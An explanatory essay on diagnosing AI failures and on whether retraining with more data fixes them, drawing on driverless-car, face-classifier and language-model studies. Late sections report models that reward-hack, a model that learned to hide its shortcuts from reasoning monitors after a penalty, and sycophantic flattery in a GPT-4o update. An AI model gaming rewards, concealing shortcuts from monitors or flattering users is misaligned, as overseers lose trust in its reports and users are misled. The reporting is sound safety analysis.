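The NTSB also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. When police drove the same car towards an officer in similar dark clothes, under the same street lighting, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

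The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had no safety division, and about five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Retraining the driving software would not have fixed these problems.

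This test is fair only if the person has the same information as the system. In the recordings from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Someone judging from the video alone might have concluded that the car had almost no warning, but its radar and laser scanner had detected her more than five seconds before impact.

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, applies a similar test to the American missile strike that killed 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to an outdated database entry that listed the school as a military site. Santoro argues that a person consulting the database would have made the same mistake, so the fault lay in the information supplied for the decision, not in a model's training. That is true of a person who looked only at the database,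 but the school had been separate from the neighbouring military compound for at least a decade, so an analyst who checked recent images might have caught the error.

### Finding the part that failed

In a system made of several parts, an early mistake can make a later part look faulty. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems in simulation, therefore judges the planning software only against the objects that the earlier parts reported. If the perception software misses a truck and the planner steers into it, the method doesn't count this as a planning error. It judges the control software by comparing the car's movement with the plan.

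Failure to recognize objects may be a smaller part of the problem than makers' promises suggest. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies by cause the collisions of four driving planners on recorded traffic scenes. The planners had detected the object they hit in 71% to 85% of cases, depending on the planner. Teaching them to detect more objects would therefore not address the cause of most of these collisions. However, the result depends on what counts as detection. One planner labelled trucks, buses and trailers as cars, and if detection required the right label, the share of its collisions that involved undetected objects would rise to 32%.

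A planner can also find a safe path and reject it. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a planner that generates 60 possible paths and selects one. In one failure, it ranked an unsafe path above safe ones. Its developers think a stronger ranking model would help, so training might still be part of the remedy. But the training examples would have to teach the model to compare paths, which more pictures of obstacles wouldn't do.

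Researchers can check whether a planner responds to a hazard by adding that hazard to a scene and changing nothing else. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) does this with driving scenes and compares the planned paths before and after. Some planners kept to nearly the same path and drove into the danger. Others changed course, but in the wrong direction or by too little. Collision counts alone would not distinguish these failures, although a planner that doesn't react at all probably needs a different repair from one that reacts badly.

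The categories used in automated diagnosis can also favour missing data as the explanation. *CorrectAD* (2025), a system for correcting driving planners, instructs an AI model to attribute each collision to the foreground, the background or the weather, all of which are features of the scene. The model has no option for a planner that perceived the scene correctly but chose badly, so it would have to describe that failure as a difficult scene too.

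### Retraining with and without the new data

The most direct way to test whether missing data caused a failure is to train the model twice, with and without the new examples, and keep everything else the same. Engineers then compare the two versions on held-out cases similar to the failure. If the version with the new data does no better, missing data probably wasn't the cause, or the maker collected the wrong data.

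One run of each version isn't enough, because the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data but may behave very differently on other cases. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same program, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. Accuracy on the standard test averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

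With that much variation, the difference between two runs chosen at random has a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points. A maker that retrained once and saw a three-point improvement on pixelated pictures might have been lucky. If it trained ten models with the new data and ten without, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages would be about 1.1 points, so a three-point gain would be fairly convincing.

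The same problem appeared in a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting values, and accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. A retrained version could match the old one on every familiar camera type and still behave differently in a clinic that uses a different type.

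Repeated training runs also help with diagnosis. If every version fails in the same way, something in the data or the task is probably causing the failure, as the ink marks did. If only some fail, the training data may not contain enough information to separate the right rule from a wrong one. Examples chosen to separate the two could help, but more ordinary examples may not. The researchers found the same kind of variation in a larger model that had first trained on about 300 million images.

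### Face classifiers after the Gender Shades audit

Data was probably a large part of why commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. In 2017 an audit called Gender Shades tested three companies' programs on photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by sex and skin tone. The auditors sent the companies the results that December and named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

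| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

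IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates. The improvement also counts against the rival explanation that photographs of darker skin contain too little detail for a program to work with. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini pointed out that such large gains show physics wasn't the core of the problem. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so they must have contained enough detail.

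But the companies didn't publish the make-up of their new training sets or say how much they had changed the algorithms. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare versions with and without the new data to see how much of the gain came from it. Amazon's and Kairos's high error rates suggest that the other three hadn't merely benefited from progress across the industry, but they don't prove it, because there are no 2017 figures for either company.

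The benchmark covered only gender classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms, many of them at checking whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, and warned that companies may tune their products to the audited task. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the published paper on the benchmark gave enough information to rebuild the set.

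The error rate also depended on which answers the testers counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of the auditors' figure. IBM counted only answers in which its program was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every face the program detected. The auditors' figures still leave out faces that a program failed to detect.

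### Tracing an error to training examples

Data attribution starts from a wrong output and looks for the training examples that did most to produce it. The influence of example i can be defined as

I_i = ℓ(θ₋ᵢ) − ℓ(θ)

where ℓ(θ) is the penalty for the model's output on the case in question, and ℓ(θ₋ᵢ) is the penalty after training without example i. A negative value means that the example made the error worse. Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model once for every example, which is usually far too expensive. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the common shortcut, which estimates how the output would change if the example counted for slightly more in training.

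Attribution helps find wrong labels. If a car drove onto a closed ramp and the most influential examples are closed ramps labelled "open", engineers can correct those labels instead of collecting more data. Mistakes shared by many examples are harder to find one example at a time, because removing a single bad label may change little when a thousand others have the same mistake. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) therefore scores groups of examples by how much more uncertain the model would become without them.

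The estimates have limits. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that TRAK, a widely used method, can rank examples in the wrong order but reliably finds the most influential ones, which may be enough to find a batch of bad labels. For methods that follow a model's changes throughout training, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that users still can't tell how large the error is in a given training run.

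Attribution also can't identify examples that are absent from the training data, which is a serious weakness when the question is whether data is missing. It doesn't directly show what to collect, either. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

One can also look for a gap in the training data by examining the model's internal values. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used simple models called probes to read a driving model's plans from those values. In a simulated scene where the model drove a single car, it collided and could no longer plan a route to its goal. When all the vehicles were driving, it also collided but recovered. The researchers suspect that a lack of single-car driving in the training data was to blame. Adding such scenes and retraining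 would test that suspicion.

### Plotting error against the amount of data

If a model fails because it has too few examples, its error should fall as the number of relevant examples grows. Engineers can check this before collecting anything new. They train the model on a small part of the existing data, then on larger parts, and measure the error each time on the same held-out cases. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fit the results to the curve

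error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, at a speed that depends on β. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose the error is 15% with 100 examples, the floor is 5% and β is 0.5. Four times as many examples would bring the error down to 10%, and 16 times as many to 7.5%, but it would never fall below 5%. Getting below the floor takes a better model or new kinds of information, such as another sensor or another medical test.

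Chen and colleagues tried this on 32,561 census records, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men, a gap of six percentage points. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four points. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women, and they estimated that unlimited data would hardly change this gap of about eight points. In a test on book reviews, however, they found that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex might remove the difference in error.

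These are estimates, and the floor is especially hard to estimate because most real datasets are too small to come near it. The curve also assumes that new examples resemble the old ones, so it can't predict the effect of adding a kind of case the data has never included. Fitting a reliable curve also requires enough failures to measure an error rate at each dataset size, and the 11 closed-lane incidents Waymo counted in the autumn of 2026 are too few.

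## How far can more data reduce a rare failure?

The curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to census records also describes much larger models. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. Without the floor, which matters only once the error gets close to it, the formula is

E = a·n^(−b)

where E is the average error, n is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by experiment.

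Suppose the exponent b is 0.3. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.3) times the data, or about ten times as much. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.3) times the data, or about 2,150 times as much. A maker with a million examples would need about ten million to halve the error and more than two billion to cut it to a tenth. If b were 0.5, cutting the error to a tenth would take only 100 times the data, so whether a plan to collect more is realistic can depend on b.

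### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo has tested whether driving models follow a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving in Waymo cars, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model used five seconds of traffic to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

Prediction error fell as a power law with the computing used in training, as long as the model and the dataset grew together. For each tenfold increase in computing, the best results came from making the model about 4.3 times as large and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the largest computing budgets, the error began to level off, and a formula with a minimum error fitted the results better than a pure power law. The researchers couldn't tell whether this minimum came from the unpredictability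 of traffic or from limits of their study, such as overlap between training examples.

They then had the models drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes chosen for variety. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision, or if it ended far ahead of or far behind where the human driver had on the route. Failures fell along a similar curve, so training at a larger scale improved simulated driving as well as prediction. However, the count mixes collisions with driving that was merely too timid or too bold, and doesn't separate out rare hazards.

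### Why a falling average can hide a rare failure

A model's average error is a weighted sum,

E = Σ p_k e_k

where p_k is the share of cases that belong to type k and e_k is the error rate on that type. Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary cases wrong and fails every time on a type that makes up one case in 100,000. Its average error is about 1.001%. If more data halves the error on ordinary cases and does nothing for the rare type, the average falls to about 0.501%. A graph of these averages would look like steady progress, although the model still fails on every rare case.

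*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* describes a model with this kind of weakness, trained to imitate recorded driving on up to 80,000 scenes. Its driving scores improved with more data but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The model also got better at disregarding distant vehicles. But in runs that ended in a collision, its internal values singled out the area around the car only in about the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The researchers note that driving datasets consist mostly of uneventful scenes, in which a model can do well while paying little attention to other vehicles.

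### Hazards that seldom appear

If a hazard occurs once in a million miles, a fleet must drive about a billion miles to record it a thousand times. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles, according to company figures in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), so they would have encountered such a hazard about 271 times. At two million miles a week, the pace NHTSA gave in October 2025, a billion miles would take nearly ten years. A larger fleet would reach a billion miles sooner, but its cars would also encounter the hazard more often while the fault remained.

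Engineers say that driving has a long tail, meaning a huge number of situations that are each very rare but together are fairly common. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, blame this rarity, along with the number of ways driving scenes can vary, for the difficulty of making driverless cars safe. If a scene had ten features with five possible values each, there would be nearly ten million combinations. Liu and Feng see the same problem in diagnosing rare diseases.

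A dangerous combination can consist entirely of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian, and a car should stop, let them cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any large training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may contain few scenes that show this difference.

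How much a fleet gains from fixing the surprises it meets depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Its maker tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the maker sees each about ten times and may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, it sees only about 1% of them. Even if it fixes those perfectly, the car will still meet a dangerous surprise about every 1.01 million miles.

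### Estimating what remains unseen

The two imaginary test programmes would each record about 1,000 surprises, so the total wouldn't tell the maker which situation it was in. The number of repeats would. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to use such repeats while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(next case is of a new type) ≈ f₁/N

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of observations. Suppose engineers sort 20 closed-lane incidents and find that eight involved cones, five involved ramp signs and three involved police cars, while the other four were each unlike anything else. Then f₁ is 4, and the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 4/20, or 20%.

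In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind would appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the estimate would be 99%. A maker that got the second result would know that fixing past failures one at a time was achieving very little.

The estimate is rough when incidents are few. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/N for N incidents, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points with 20 incidents and 2.5 points with 1,000. The method also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones, which may not hold when a fleet moves to a new city.

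A harder problem is deciding what counts as a type. An engineer who puts every closed lane in one category will find no new types, but may find that every incident is new after dividing them by lighting, signs and road layout. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how much this choice matters for data from wearable motion sensors in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They first divided about 1,500 short recordings of two people into 14 activities. When they also separated the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they had 78 categories, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples. With even finer categories, they estimated that about 95% of real use would fall into those with fewer than five examples.

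The figure was about the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. This is less striking than it sounds, because a sample this small can't include five examples each of very many diagnoses. A model may also do well on a category with few examples if that category closely resembles a common one. The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for predicting how often a system will fail.

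### Rare things in image models

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 34 models that match pictures with text or generate pictures from it. They compiled 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animals and activities, and counted how often each appeared in the models' training data. Performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples improved performance about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

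The pattern remained even without the 50 million training pictures, out of 200 million, that were most similar to the test pictures. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions. Generating data therefore doesn't remove the need for many examples, although the maker can choose which examples to generate.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets. Concepts that were rare in one set tended to be rare in the others, so bigger sets had much the same gaps as smaller ones. A company that gathers more data from its usual source may get mostly more of what it already has.

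Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of common objects. Some of that gap may be unrelated to the amount of data, since even people find it hard to tell one small brown snake from another. The gap narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. That is a reason for optimism about scale, but these models are now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about how today's much larger ones handle rare objects.

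### Choosing examples instead of waiting for them

A maker that knows which failure it has to fix is in a much better position than one trying to anticipate every surprise, because it doesn't have to wait for a billion miles of driving. It can search its recordings for the hazard, generate it on a computer, or stage it, as Waymo did with school buses in an Austin parking lot.

Engineers can also give more weight to the rare examples they already have. In the training set with ten pictures of a certain road closure among a million images, giving each of the ten a weight of 10,000 raises their share of the total weight from one hundred-thousandth to about 9%. The model can then no longer reach a low average error while getting them wrong. But with only ten pictures, it may fit them perfectly by relying on irrelevant details, such as the colour of a truck parked beside the cones.

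In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a maker can gain by choosing its data carefully. The researchers, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, started with a planner trained on 1,000 ten-second driving clips and had about 31,500 more to choose from, recorded in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They used small trial runs to estimate how quickly clips from each city would improve the planner, then repeatedly took the next clip from the city with the largest expected gain. Boston and Singapore clips helped most at first, while Pittsburgh clips kept helping for longer.

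Adding 4,000 clips this way raised the planner's score from 72.0 to 84.3 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for 4,000 clips chosen at random. The method could match the random selection's score with about 82% fewer clips. But choosing the clips on which the planner was least certain, a common way of finding hard examples, raised the score only to 73.5. A company that says it is training on its hardest cases may therefore be improving its system less than one that chooses clips at random.

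The score combines nine measures of safety, rule-following and comfort, so readers can't tell from it whether the planner improved on any particular rare hazard. Baniodeh and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, which used 30,000 hours of driving in 23 kinds of scene. Zheng's team found significant gains from giving rare scenes a larger share of the training data.

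Driverless cars can also learn from the traffic around them. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, every ten miles of observed driving was as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff. Observed miles are plentiful because one car at a busy junction can record dozens of others. They may also show how other drivers dealt with hazards that the car itself has never faced. But some drivers set a bad example. In Austin one January morning, four human drivers passed a loading school bus before a Waymo car did the same.

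### Simulation and models that generalise

Simulation lets a model practise dangerous situations without endangering anyone. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* also covers a model that learned by trial and error in a simulator. It collided much less often than the model that imitated recorded drivers, although it trained on no more than 10,000 scenes. In most of its few remaining collisions, it too singled out the danger only in the last second.

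The researchers tested both models in simulation, which may favour the one trained there. Neither they nor Waymo repeated their tests on real roads, so the studies don't show how much of the improvement would remain with glare or a dirty camera. Koopman adds that simulation tests only what its designers have thought of. Engineers who know about a closed lane can vary its cones, lighting and traffic in thousands of ways, but they won't prepare a car for a police traffic break if they haven't thought to simulate one.

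Some engineers expect large models to handle situations that nobody anticipated. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by pedestrians, even though nobody programmed those responses. But that much driving would include many construction zones, so a model that handles them well may have learned from plentiful examples. A fairer test would be to leave one kind of hazard out of the training data and measure how well the model handles it.

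Including such scenes in the data also doesn't guarantee success. The recordings in Waymo's scaling study included construction zones and road closures, yet Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in both spring and autumn 2026. These incidents make a promise to add more closures to the data less reassuring, though they don't show that training on closures failed. The cars may not run the models from that study, and city closures may look quite different from freeway ones.

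Koopman doubts that more data will be enough, partly because there are too many rare situations to collect and partly because retraining on a known one may not work. He overstates the role of training data when he says that any driverless-car mistake not caused by an equipment fault must come from something under-represented in training. In Tempe, Uber's software waited a second before braking because engineers had designed it to. Koopman thinks companies could accept some remaining risk if they caught enough rare situations, but he expects that to take at least a decade, if it happens at all. Until then, he argues, driverless cars will depend on remote staff to handle what the software can't.

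### What fleets' crash records add

Waymo's cars have a good record in ordinary traffic. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared them with human drivers in the same areas and years. The three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Until 2025, federal rules made driverless-car companies report minor scrapes that most drivers wouldn't report, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

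Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

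Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover far more driving. Across 271 million miles, the company reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026).

These records fit the view that learning from a lot of driving improves average safety, and they are the best reason to take the promise of more data seriously. They don't isolate the effect of the data, because Waymo's cars also have laser scanners, detailed maps and remote staff, and are never driven by someone drunk. To separate these effects, Waymo would have to compare versions of its software trained on different amounts of data, as it did in simulation.

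A good average can also hide local failures. Waymo says Austin accounted for 15.8 million of its roughly 221 million driverless miles up to March 2026, or about 7%, so even a serious problem there would barely change the company's overall crash rate. The school-bus violations wouldn't change it at all, because none of those Waymo reported to NHTSA had caused a collision.

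## Can retraining repair one failure without causing another?

Waymo said its August 2025 software release led its cars to drive around stopped school buses. Retraining can cause such regressions even when the new data is perfectly suited to fixing the original failure, because the model uses the same parameters for every case.

### Why a change for one case affects others

Suppose a model takes a closed ramp for an open one, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Call this picture A. The effect on some other picture, B, is approximately

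change in B's penalty ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where η is the size of the shift, and g_A and g_B are lists of numbers, called gradients, that give how fast each picture's penalty rises as each parameter increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the shift helps with B as well. If it is close to zero, B hardly changes, and if it is negative, B gets worse. B might be an open ramp with a few cones left on the shoulder. A shift that makes the model treat cones as a sign of closure would push it towards the wrong answer there.

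Each shift is tiny, but retraining makes a great many of them. If engineers train only on the new pictures, training doesn't penalise errors on the old ones, and the model can lose much of what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the 1980s. Engineers usually guard against it by mixing old examples in with the new. This protects average performance, but *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that minimising average error does not constrain the result on any particular case.

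### Newly wrong cases behind a better average

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96% but makes 2% of cases newly wrong. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
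| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Half of the new model's errors are ones the old model didn't make. Whether the update is an improvement depends on what those errors are. If the 300 fixes prevented needless stops and the 200 new errors are failures to stop for someone in the road, the new model is much more dangerous, even though it is more accurate.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how common negative flips are in image classifiers, meaning cases that the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. They compared two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures. Replacing one copy with the other would make about 5% of the answers newly wrong without improving overall accuracy.

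In another experiment, the researchers doubled the number of training pictures in every category, which is close to what a maker promises after a failure. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, yet 3.98% of the test pictures went from right to wrong. The new model must therefore have corrected about 8.9% of the test pictures, so it broke nearly one for every two it fixed. Starting from the old model's parameters rather than from scratch did not prevent these new errors. They tended to occur on pictures for which a group of models gave uncertain predictions, but the predictions were also uncertain for many pictures without new errors, which makes it hard to predict where an update will cause them.

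Giving extra weight in training to the pictures that the old model got right helped a little on a test of common objects but made things worse on a test of plant and animal species. Yan and colleagues had more success penalizing the new model for departing from the old model's output, with a penalty six times as heavy for pictures the old model had classified correctly. In the experiment with doubled data, this cut the share of newly wrong pictures from 3.98% to 2.85%, but it also lost about a quarter of the accuracy gained from the extra data. Averaging the answers of 16 models reduced the number of newly wrong pictures further, but it required running all 16.

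### When people have learned where a model fails

Negative flips do extra damage when a person supervises the system, because people learn from experience when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a prediction tool reliable for elderly patients. An update then raises the tool's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting it for them and makes wrong decisions that she would not have made before the update.

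In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. A worker earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Workers could also decline the advice, for no gain or loss. To make money, they had to learn which objects the adviser got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more if the improved adviser made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they earned less than they would have with the old one.

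The workers' results recovered as they learned the new pattern, so the harm was partly temporary. But each mistake they learned from lost them only a few cents, while a driver supervising Autopilot or a doctor would have to learn from errors that could injure someone.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained models that predict whether a hospital patient will die, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. One simple model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it was right on only 40% of the cases that the old version had got right. The score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can improve while many individual predictions get worse. A small neural network stayed right on 76% of such cases. Both results probably overstate the usual loss, since a model built from 200 examples is a poor starting point and few makers increase their data 25-fold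 in one update.

### What language models lose

More recent studies have looked for the same losses in large language models, which companies routinely train further for particular uses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models' answers to each question before and after such training, correcting for lucky guesses. They argue that averages are misleading here because remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but greater on questions about culture and general knowledge. Performance in mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models generally forgot less.

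A model may still have some of the knowledge it seems to lose in retraining. One model that had trained further on programming would answer a question about a president and then go on to write computer code, which made the answer hard to pick out. An engineer may be able to recover the answer with a better prompt, but the surviving knowledge is of little help to a user who relied on the old behaviour.

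*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found more serious losses by testing how models behave as well as what they know. After training on legal material, a model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across several languages fell by 16.4%. A company that ran only the first two tests would have concluded that the update was harmless, even though it made the model worse for users who don't write in English.

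Neither study found a dependable way to prevent forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models didn't reliably reduce it. Thede and colleagues reduced it by limiting how much the model could change, but this also lost some of the intended improvement. Yan and colleagues had already found the same trade-off in much smaller models.

### Removing the sign of a failure

Retraining can also make a failure harder to see without making it less common. For example, if a car maker responded to complaints about sudden braking by training its cars to brake less readily for everything, including pedestrians, the complaints would stop well before anyone had measured the new danger.

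Google has documented a side effect of a training penalty in a language model. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one common kind of training, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A model can score well through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

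Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, solution features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If those features are a good guide, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training, 112 of them silent, there were about 1,260 at the end, about 460 of them silent. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

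The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, because mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that when a penalty depends on an imperfect monitor, more training can make a model better at evading it.

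Training doesn't always have this effect. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. To tell whether a model is cheating less or hiding it better, testers have to examine the work itself, for instance by running the model's code on problems it hasn't seen. It is harder to predict which of the two a training run will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training, which researchers have so far studied mostly through qualitative arguments.

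### Testing an update before release

Software engineers look for regressions with a regression suite, a fixed collection of tests that every new version must pass. For an AI system, the suite should include past failures and a wide range of cases that the old version handled well. It may need to be large; the one that Thede and colleagues assembled draws on 28 existing benchmarks and has about 19,300 test cases. A suite can only catch the kinds of regression that somebody thought to test for. It also becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, because the cases are then no longer a held-out test.

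Engineers learn more from a test suite if they compare the old and new models case by case. In the example with 10,000 cases, they would get a list of the 200 that only the new model got wrong and could check whether any were dangerous. They could also retrain a second version without the new data, as they would when diagnosing a failure, to see how many of those errors come from retraining alone.

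A silent trial, which engineers often call shadow mode, extends the comparison to real use. The new model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old one's outputs have any effect. Engineers study the cases where the two disagree. This works well for a model that reads X-rays, because its answer doesn't change the X-ray, but less well for a car. If the new software would have pulled away from a school bus while the old software waited, the recording shows the disagreement but not what would have happened next. Studying disagreements also misses any mistake that both versions would have made.

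### Gradual release and rollback

A maker can limit the harm from regressions its tests miss by releasing an update to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and still had to withdraw it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and went along with them, even encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

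According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. More data from users therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy.

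OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery and the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

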